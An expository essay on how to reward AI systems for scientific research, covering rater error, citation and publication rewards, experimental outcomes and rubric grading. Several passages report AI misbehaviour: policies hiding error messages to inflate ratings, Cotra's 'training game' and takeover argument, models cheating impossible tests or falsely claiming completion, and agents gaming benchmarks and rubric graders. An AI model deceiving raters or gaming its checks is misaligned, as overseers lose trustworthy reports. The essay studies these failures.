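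Over-optimisation happens even with reward models whose scores look normal. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on the quality of the work. Suppose, in a variation on one of their examples, that raters judge very good and very bad plans perfectly but are unsure about plans within one standard deviation of the average, where their errors have a standard deviation of 2. Their ratings are still correct on average at every level of quality. The plans rated above 1 are the top 37%, and their average quality is 0.74. Raising the bar to 3 keeps only the top 5%, but their average quality falls to 0.34, because outstanding plans are so rare that nearly all the plans above the higher bar are middling ones that the raters overrated.

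### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can also go wrong because they do not see everything the policy did, as with the robot hand. An AI agent might run hundreds of experiments and give its supervisor a ten-page summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training then rewards. In their model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened and rates the work accordingly:

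$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Here s is what the policy did, o(s) is the part the rater sees, and G is the true value of a course of events. B is the probability the rater assigns to each course of events, s′, that could have produced what they see. Training increases G_obs, the apparent value, rather than G. The model otherwise assumes favourable conditions, in which raters want the right things, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve, and the trainers have unlimited ratings.

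Even so, training can favour a policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse. Lang and colleagues prove that such a policy must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy gets a higher rating than the best policy while making raters overestimate its work more. In overjustification, it does worse work than the best policy but makes raters underestimate its work less. The proof starts from the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the worse policy than for the best one, so the worse policy must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate or both.

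In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, while a person sees only a log. The installation may fail, and the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. A success would still appear in the log, but a failure would leave no entry, so the person could not tell whether the agent failed or never tried. If the person tends to assume it never tried, hiding errors earns a higher rating. An agent that reports only the experiments that worked would benefit in the same way.

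A person can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no entry unless the agent turns on a long, detailed log that the person dislikes reading. A very suspicious person will take the missing entry to mean the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. Going through the work in detail for the full hour would tell the adviser more about it but leave no time to decide what to do next.

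Trainers could correct for what raters do not see if they knew what raters assume. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the software examples, with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three versions, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had hidden errors, so no number of ratings could show how much the person would mind the hiding. With real raters, trainers would also have to learn each person's assumptions. They could instead pay for a full inspection of some of the work, or let raters question the policy about what it did.

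### From measurable goals to scientific research

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 robot paper, applied a similar argument to society in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but it does not work for helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Christiano also gives an example closer to science, the difference between making someone feel less uncertain and increasing their knowledge of the world. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the difference because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

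Christiano expects people to rely on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profits or reported crime. For a while, he expects, they will notice when a stand-in fails and fix it. As the systems become more complex, finding fixes will also take trial and error, which will depend on other measurable goals. His essay is a forecast and reports no experiments. He also concedes that in the short term the effects might look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, which would make them hard to recognise. The equivalent in science would be a growing number of persuasive papers that add little to understanding.

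Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, makes the argument about research. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict and imitate, then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with rewards that depend heavily on people's judgement of its actions and results. A model able to do research would also understand how its training works and what its raters believe.

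Whenever the raters are wrong and Alex knows it, Alex gets a higher reward for agreeing with them than for telling the truth. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get a higher reward for hiding or softening the discovery. Using the best scholars of the age as raters would not solve the problem, since they would also believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. Cotra calls this behaviour "playing the training game", and Alex, unlike the robot, would do it knowingly.

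Cotra expects Alex to behave better in everyday situations if it has better raters, must explain its work and faces tests that tempt it to cheat. But each measure also changes what earns a reward, and Alex would adapt to the change. It could still mislead raters wherever it had information that no available rater had. That is a serious problem for a research model, whose purpose is to find out things nobody knows.

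The essay also argues that Alex would eventually try to take control from humans. That conclusion depends on further assumptions, including a company that races ahead with only basic safety measures, but the point about ratings does not depend on it. The point does require training to find the dishonest strategy. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the policy has tried, so it does not reinforce a lie the policy never tells. The robot started from random movements, whereas a language model starts from human writing, and the drift penalty can keep it close to that starting point. A model that was honest early in training might therefore stay honest. Cotra considers this possible but thinks it unwise to rely on training to miss a strategy that gets higher ratings. In 2022, models were not capable enough for a direct test, though researchers have since run experiments on whether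 training leads models to mislead raters.

### Why mistakes in AI research may be hard to find

Bowkis and colleagues consider a more immediate plan, in which AI agents do alignment research and people use the results to decide whether the next model is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, agents trained on flawed human judgement will make mistakes, and reviewers will find these harder to spot than the mistakes in human research.

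Their main reason is the selection effect, in which training on approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent writing a test for *scheming* (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) might name the file scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to check the file name. Strange mistakes like this are less convincing as a permanent obstacle, because reviewers can learn to look for them once they know about them. It is harder to see what reviewers could do about arguments that people can't follow, which Bowkis and colleagues expect in some research on very advanced AI.

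Agents can also produce more papers than people have time to review carefully, and copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Suppose that ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the probability is at least 5%. Even if each study was done carefully and reported its uncertainty accurately, a reader who treated them as independent would be far too confident. The same problem affects judgements of a whole field's progress, because its papers share methods and assumptions.

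A flawed measure can spread mistakes in a similar way. Human researchers now define most of the measures that agents try to improve, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start proposing their own. A hidden flaw in one of these measures would affect all the work that used it.

They also tested models from the spring of 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present failed work as successful, but not that reviewers miss it, because the developers knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

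### Whether science would correct the mistakes

Human scientists also misjudge research, and science has advanced anyway. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, which most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. The idea had little evidence for it, but it survived until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists kept building on ideas and testing them, and the bad ones eventually failed. On this view, the same process would eventually expose a persuasive but mistaken paper by an AI system.

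Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields. They think the process works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are not. They make an exception for alignment because a mistaken assurance of safety could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Other alignment researchers are more hopeful. They expect they can produce small, harmless versions of such failures in the laboratory and test remedies on them.

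Correction can also come late. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a scenario in which AI systems use faked data to promote new algorithms. People use some of the algorithms for a while before unexpected behaviour leads them to investigate. If each test took years, as tests often do in medicine, a policy could produce thousands of attractive plans before the first results arrived. A failed experiment corrects the scientific record, but the policy will keep producing the same kind of plan unless the trainers use the result to change the reward.

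### Whether poor feedback could train a researcher at all

Some of Cotra's critics doubted that a model like Alex could exist. In 2022, a machine learning researcher put the chance that this kind of training would produce a system able to do all of scientific research at roughly zero. The hardest parts of research, such as having new ideas and judging them, are the ones people struggle to give good feedback on. The feedback also comes rarely, after a long series of actions, whereas training on human ratings had worked best on short tasks with frequent and accurate feedback. The researcher expected such training to produce a research assistant at most. If that is right, ratings might still reward worthless plans that look good, but they would not produce a scientist that knew more than its raters.

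Others replied that a similar argument in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer design behind modern language models, would have ruled out many things that these models could do five years later. They also pointed out that feedback can be good in some fields, such as mathematics.

Later progress has counted against the critic's forecast but partly supported the reason for it. By 2026, according to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents were already working to improve alignment methods, using a measure of success that human researchers had defined. But the large gains in mathematics and code came from training with automatic checks, not from the route the critic doubted. On hard-to-supervise tasks, Bowkis and colleagues, much like Leike, see minimal progress despite considerable effort. Agents have therefore become much better at carrying out research, while trainers still lack a reliable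 way to reward research judgement. Such an agent could write correct code and analyse its data properly in a study that was not worth doing, and a rater impressed by the execution might score it highly.

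## The case for rewarding measured outcomes

If people cannot reliably rate a research plan, trainers could wait and reward its results. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They call a rating "human prejudgement" when someone gives it before seeing any consequences, as when an expert scores a proposed experiment. They argue that training on such ratings usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover better strategies that its raters undervalue.

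If raters undervalue a good plan, training makes the policy less likely to propose it. This limits the policy to plans that raters can recognise as good. Those may be much better than the plans raters could produce themselves, but in science the limit could still exclude a great deal. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on the expert answers of 1,000 years ago, which might have explained physics in theistic terms, and one trained on those of 300 years ago, which would have gone no further than Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles.

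Silver and Sutton would replace prejudgement with *grounded rewards*, which come from the system's environment. For example, a system looking for stronger materials could be rewarded for measured tensile strength. People's reports can count too, if they describe a consequence. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who has only read the recipe is prejudging it. Similarly, a chemist can supply an outcome reward after using a new method for a year, but not after only reading the proposal.

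The precedents come from games and mathematics, where success could be tested exactly. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. For broader goals, Silver and Sutton suggest a network that combines several measurements to suit the user, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter. The user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time, so people would still decide what to measure and whether the measurements served their purpose. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their proposal, strongly disputes that Silver and Sutton know how to make such systems follow human wishes.

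### Training on citations

Citation counts are the most plentiful record of what happened later to research ideas. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 million papers to build 720,341 pairs of papers. Each pair came from the same field and about the same date, but one paper had significantly more citations. The matching matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others.

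The team trained language models to judge which of two papers has more citations. Each judge reads the titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In tests, each judge saw every pair twice, in both orders, and had to be right both times to score. Guessing independently each time would score 25%. Training raised the score of a judge with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much more general model. On papers from 2025, which were published after the training data ended, training raised its score from 71.7% to 83.1%. Two of the judges also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched by author and institution, and on pairs matched by topic, so they had learned more than which names and subjects attract citations.

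The team then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train an idea-writer. Given a highly cited paper, the idea-writer proposes a group of follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other in a round robin. With G ideas in the group, the reward for idea i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i}{G-1}$$

In a group of five, an idea that beats three of the other four gets a reward of 0.75. The average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are, so the reward shows which ideas are better than others in the group, but not whether any is worth pursuing.

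Three other language models compared the trained idea-writer's proposals with those of the same model before training. By majority vote, they chose the trained version for 81.5% of 200 papers. However, the team also trained a copy using a judge that had not been trained on citations, and this copy won 73.0% of the time. On papers published after the training period, the figures were 83.0% and 70.5%. Well over half of the gain above 50% therefore required no information about citations.

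Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, so the ideas have no citations. The idea-writer is instead rewarded for predicted citations, which brings back the prediction gap and the risk of over-optimisation. The judge also learned from published papers, whose writers had usually done the work they described, whereas an abstract for an untested idea can promise a result that nobody has obtained.

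Using language models for the final verdict adds another problem. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge that reads only the finished text cannot determine whether anyone checked a claim against the literature. In a pilot for that project, a model judge treated a citation of earlier work as a sign that an idea was unoriginal. A model that generates ideas could do well with such a judge by leaving out its sources.

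Citations also partly reflect opinion. This opinion is better informed than a rating of a plan, because someone citing a paper can read its results and has found some use for them. But researchers tend to cite fashionable work and may overlook an important paper for years. Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter judge, trained only on citations, also picked the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5% of pairs from a machine learning conference. It scored lower on citations, although the conference pairs may have been easier. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two people judging the likely impact of research proposals agreed 80.0% of the time, while people and the citation-trained judge agreed 76.7% of the time. Learning to predict citations seems to teach a model much of what researchers already like, including any mistaken preferences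 they share.

The approach has spread despite these problems. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trains a reward model on citations, adjusted for year of publication, and scores each idea against a stated research goal. It describes impact as a delayed real-world signal. Training on old papers shortens the delay because they already have their citations, but the reward can reflect only what fields valued when those citations were made.

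### Training on publication decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations take years to build up and depend partly on a journal's prestige and an author's connections. They instead trained models on where papers appeared. With help from experts in each field, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, author or journal. The models learned from thousands of these pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier.

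Gong and colleagues tested the models most thoroughly in management, on 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, from articles published after June 2025. For comparison, 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged eight of the pitches each, and 174 junior researchers judged about 15 each.

| Who or what judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading language models, on average | 31.1% |
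| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering | 40.3% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained directly on the tiers | 59.2% |

The majority figures leave out ties, which occurred among the editors and board members on 31 of the 120 pitches. In the other seven fields, which had no human panels, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

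The model predicted publication much better than the experts, but this does not make it a better judge of research. Predictions were scored against the journal that published the paper, and the journal's reviewers had seen the methods and results. When an expert rated a pitch highly and the paper appeared in a minor journal, the expert may still have been right about the idea. The models were also trained on 4,479 labelled examples, which showed where Gong and colleagues drew the lines between tiers. The editors and board members agreed moderately on which pitches were better, but hardly at all on the exact tier.

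Much of the trained model's advantage seems to come from knowing where the boundaries between tiers fall. When it only had to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training on the tiers and 84.3% after. A general model can also do better when it has more to read. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review* (2026) found that finance papers a language model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of three top journals within two years. The useful information came from the model's judgements of correctness and exposition, which it could hardly have made from a pitch without methods or results.

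Gong and colleagues take reinforcement learning's poor result as a sign that research judgement is tacit, meaning that people can exercise it but can't put it into words. But they tried only one reinforcement learning set-up, and only in management. Tong and colleagues' citation judge also learned by reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering, and its accuracy rose considerably.

Publication decisions are themselves ratings by referees and editors, so a reward based on thousands of them still contains the referees' shared errors. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit reviewers' documented preference for incremental work over novel work. Standards also change. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 correctly judged 46.7% of the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer decisions. The model trained on older decisions also called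 about 50% too many papers exceptional. Gong and colleagues propose using such models to sort submissions and leaving the uncertain cases to people. The most confident tenth of the models' predictions were 94.6% correct on average.

### Training on experimental results

Citations and paper acceptances don't test whether an idea works. In machine learning, a computer can often test an idea within hours by running the experiment. Anthropic has used this speed to build *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that propose a method, try it and receive a score.

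In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine of these agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. People may face the same problem with AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by the method} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

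If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model is right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a new method that trains the same model to be right 75% of the time scores 0.75, because it closes 15 of the 20 percentage points between them. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

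Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. The agents developed their methods on chat data. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best worked on mathematics but made results on code worse. One of the top methods produced no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The agents had partly found methods that worked only for particular models and data.

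A second project, in August 2026, compared agents with a larger group of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The team scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The top-scoring method for each problem also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

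The human comparison involved 28 researchers, who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

The size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on which human proposals they are compared with. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct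 comparison between people and agents.

They also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When agents get a score every half hour or so, a good starting idea may matter little because they can try so many others. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste, much as Leike hopes.

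Benchmark scores test whether an idea works more directly than citations do, but they still omit part of the true goal. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check would miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all ten. A developer might consider this loss serious, and the agents' score did not include it.

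Some agents in both projects also gamed the benchmarks, raising their scores in ways that did not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of their agents' methods, but they caught the gaming and disqualified the results. Chen and colleagues found attempts at cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and none of the reported results came from those runs. Rewarding outcomes removes the rater's opinion of the work, but someone still has to check that the score measures what it is supposed to measure.

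These two projects used scores to guide a search, not to retrain the agents, so they are stronger evidence that outcomes can identify good methods than that outcomes can teach research judgement. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried both search and retraining in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. In the search, a language model proposed ideas, a program ran them, and the model saw the results before proposing more. On one task, improving a small model's mathematics, this raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student on a Stanford course. On another, it cut the training time for a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

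Si and colleagues then used the results as the reward in reinforcement learning. The average idea improved but the best idea did not, because the policy converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. An idea whose code failed to run got a reward of zero, which helps explain this convergence. A safe idea that always scores 0.5 has a higher average reward than an ambitious one that scores 0.7 but runs only 60% of the time, which averages 0.42. Yet a scientist looking for a discovery would want the ambitious idea, because a failed attempt does little harm and only the best result matters.

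### Why most research is hard to repeat

Si and colleagues' experiments were quick, but scoring them still took a lot of hardware. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same set-up, reports that each batch of ideas required 256 graphics chips running in parallel for the mathematics task and 1,024 for the other task. Few fields can test hundreds of ideas at once, however much they spend.

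In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that being able to repeat a task matters as much as having a clear test of success. He says the task must be "grindable", meaning that a system can attempt it thousands of times from an identical starting point. Coding is grindable because trainers can give a thousand agents the same unfinished program and compare what they do. Ordering something from a website is just as easy to check, but the shop would soon block a thousand agents trying the same purchase. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why AI systems have been slower to learn to use computers than to write code, though there is also less suitable training data for computer use.

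Trainers can build copies of websites but not of court cases or elections. Patel argues that such outcomes may take months or years to arrive, and that nobody can replay events with one decision changed to see what made the difference. Much of science has the same difficulty. A drug trial has a clear result, but a model cannot run it a thousand times, and a failure may be due to the idea, the dose or the choice of patients. The pace of a whole science is an extreme case, because nobody can repeat a decade to compare the results.

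Long tasks also provide little information for the effort they take. A success-or-failure result provides one bit when both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. If 5% of attempts succeed, the average is about 0.29 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that an AI system may have to write more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words) to complete one difficult task, and so would learn less than one bit per million tokens. A month-long project judged this way would provide at most one bit a month.

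Luck makes this problem worse, because trainers need many results to tell which kind of research plan is better. Suppose one kind succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%. Trainers would need the results of about 290 plans of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Getting those results might take a day if the plans were half-hour experiments on a cluster of computers, but three-year laboratory projects would require 580 research teams.

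Trainers can save time by using results that already exist. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers were paid to carry out ideas by hand. The paper proposes reward models that learn from past results and stand in for new experiments. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supplies suitable training data, with 11,488 pairs of ideas labelled by which did better on a benchmark. A reward model trained this way can score a new plan immediately, but the score is still a prediction, so over-optimisation remains a risk.

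Patel proposes that AI systems learn from the jobs they already do. A system might work with someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and keep what it had learned if the rating was good. This is still a human rating, but the person gives it after seeing a week of results, which by Silver and Sutton's distinction is better than prejudgement. Such a rating would help less with research whose value takes years to appear.

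### How a poor measure can still help

Supporters of outcome rewards can accept most of these objections. A measured outcome can improve on human ratings without being more accurate, as long as its errors have different causes.

In the earlier model of selection, the best-rated of 100 plans had an average quality of only 0.79 when rating errors had a standard deviation of 3, and more raters with the same errors did not help. Suppose the trainers instead carry out all 100 plans and measure an outcome that is just as inaccurate as the ratings, but whose errors are independent of them. Averaging the two reduces the error's standard deviation from 3 to about 2.1, and the quality of the winner rises to

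$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1 + 2.12^2}} \approx 1.07$$

Measured outcomes help more when a reward model learns from many of them. If raters favoured plans with a fashionable method, which succeed 10% of the time, over plain ones that succeed 20% of the time, more ratings would only make the reward model more confident in the fashionable method. A single result would be almost no evidence of which kind is better, but a thousand results for each would show about 100 successes against 200.

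Experimental results can correct expert opinion. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well language models and human experts could predict which of two ideas from conference papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas and given a tool for finding related papers, was right on 64.4% of pairs in language processing and beat 25 human experts by a large margin. It was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, all published after the original model's training data ended. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing, so the trained model had evidently learned something from past results that neither general knowledge nor expertise supplied.

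Citations and publication decisions offer less of this correction, because the people who make them belong to the same fields as the raters. If a whole field overrates a method, papers that use it will get good reviews and plenty of citations. Experiments are more independent of the field's opinions, but they measure something narrower. Each pair in the 2025 test contained two ideas for the same task, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The results could show which idea was more effective, but not whether the task was worth working on.

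## The case for helping the judge

Even with outcome rewards, somebody has to decide which problems are worth an experiment. Proponents of scalable oversight would leave these decisions to people and give them more help. Human judgement would remain the standard, but the judgement gap would shrink because the judge could see more of what matters.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rater who scores a research plan 6 out of 10 has weighed its method, controls and cost all at once. A rubric replaces that hard question with several easier ones, which a language model can answer for thousands of plans. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the answers into a reward:

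$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the grading model marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Each pitfall criterion names a mistake and has a weight of 0.9, and the work earns those points by avoiding the mistake.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. One of their research goals was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation language models read before using software tools. The six criteria below are shortened versions of items in their ten-item rubric for that goal. The weights follow Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, but the labels and grades are illustrative.

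| Criterion | Label and weight | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system runs without manual work | Essential, 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| It revises the documentation using models' experience with the tools | Essential, 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| It tries out a wide range of ways to use each tool | Important, 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| It can tell when to stop revising | Important, 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| It works with several language models | Optional, 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
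| It avoids a steep rise in cost as the number of tools grows | Pitfall, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.6 | | 3.0 |

The reward is 3.0/4.6, or about 0.65. Training then works as it does with any other reward.

### Where the criteria come from

In work presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer to each question. They trained a small policy on the resulting rewards and compared it with one trained on a language model's overall score from 1 to 10. They report relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The best version showed the grading model the whole rubric and asked for a single score instead of using the formula above.

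Model-written rubrics worked better when the model had reference answers to work from. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, training with these rubrics led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% when the model wrote them without reference answers. Training with the physicians' own rubrics did about as well, at 34.8%, while training on overall scores alone gave 23.9%.

New research has no reference answer, so Goel and colleagues took their criteria from published papers. One language model read each paper, described the research problem and listed what a good plan would need. Another chose the ten best criteria. The policy received only the problem. The grader, a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, also received the criteria and a sample solution, which made grading easier than planning. It also checked each relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including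 whether the plan was specific and worth its cost. All criteria counted equally, and plans longer than 750 words lost points because a longer plan can meet more criteria just by mentioning more.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the trained model with plans from the original one for 100 research goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, and the work took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans scored an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They expected the trained model's plan to lead to better research outcomes in 73% of comparisons, but found it clearer to carry out in only 44% and more feasible in only 36%. Training had made the plans more thorough but also more complicated.

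The experts considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. But a rubric based on a paper can favour the paper's own solution. One criterion in the full rubric for the documentation problem is that the system should learn by trial and error, as people do with a new tool. A plan with a better method would lose that point. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study could not show whether the rubrics marked down better methods. The study also left judgements of novelty and value to the people who set the goals, so it tested only part of research judgement.

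### Meeting the criteria without improving the work

Because the formula adds up points, a plan can make up for a serious failure with several small successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a weakness that training will exploit. Suppose a second plan for the documentation problem meets every criterion in the table except the one about learning from models' experience, which was the point of the project. It earns 3.6 of the 4.6 points, for a reward of 0.78, and beats the first plan's 0.65. One remedy is to group criteria so that a plan gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. If the two essential criteria form one item worth 2.0, the second plan's reward falls to 0.57 and the first plan's stays the same.

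The grader can also give credit for criteria that the work does not meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, as Gunjal and colleagues had, and checked its grades against three of the strongest models available. The policies increasingly learned to satisfy the grader instead of the criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which a policy had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

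About a third of the false credits came from criteria with several parts, where the grader accepted an answer that covered only some of them. In another third, the grader assumed the answer contained something it never stated. Most of the rest went to answers that were roughly on topic but did not make the required point. A research plan could get undeserved credit in the same ways, for example by mentioning a control group without explaining how to choose it.

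A stronger grader greatly reduced the problem. With GPT-OSS-120B, the three models rejected between 15% and 28% of new credits, and the share did not rise during training. But even a perfect grader can apply only the criteria it has. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training with the stronger grader, judges using the rubrics preferred the later answers, while judges without them preferred the earlier ones. The later answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. All these judges were AI models, so the comparison does not establish which answers people would prefer.

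Supporters of rubrics treat these as faults they can repair. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects weak criteria before training begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the policy's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits some criteria at random at each step so that the policy cannot tailor its work to a fixed list. It also has a stronger model from a different developer regrade the policy's work every 20 steps to detect when the training grader's scores have become too high. In a similar check by Goel and colleagues, their own grader's scores kept rising, but a stronger model no longer found improvement after about 120 steps, so they used the version from step 100. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use and would need human experts for this check. Better rubrics may also have limited value for research plans, since updating them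 during training brought no clear benefit in Ye and Benton's experiment.

### AI graders and flawed proposals

Rubric rewards usually depend on a language model's ability to find flaws in a plan. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions, with the results removed. It asked 12 language models whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The correct answers came from the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores, and the test left out papers on which reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores.

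On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. If 30% of a policy's plans are sound, 35% of the plans approved by a grader with these approval rates will be sound, which is hardly better than approving everything. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the standard instructions, would raise the share to 47%.

When told to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected virtually everything. Training with the lenient grader would do little to correct a policy's flaws, while training with the strict grader would often withhold reward for good plans.

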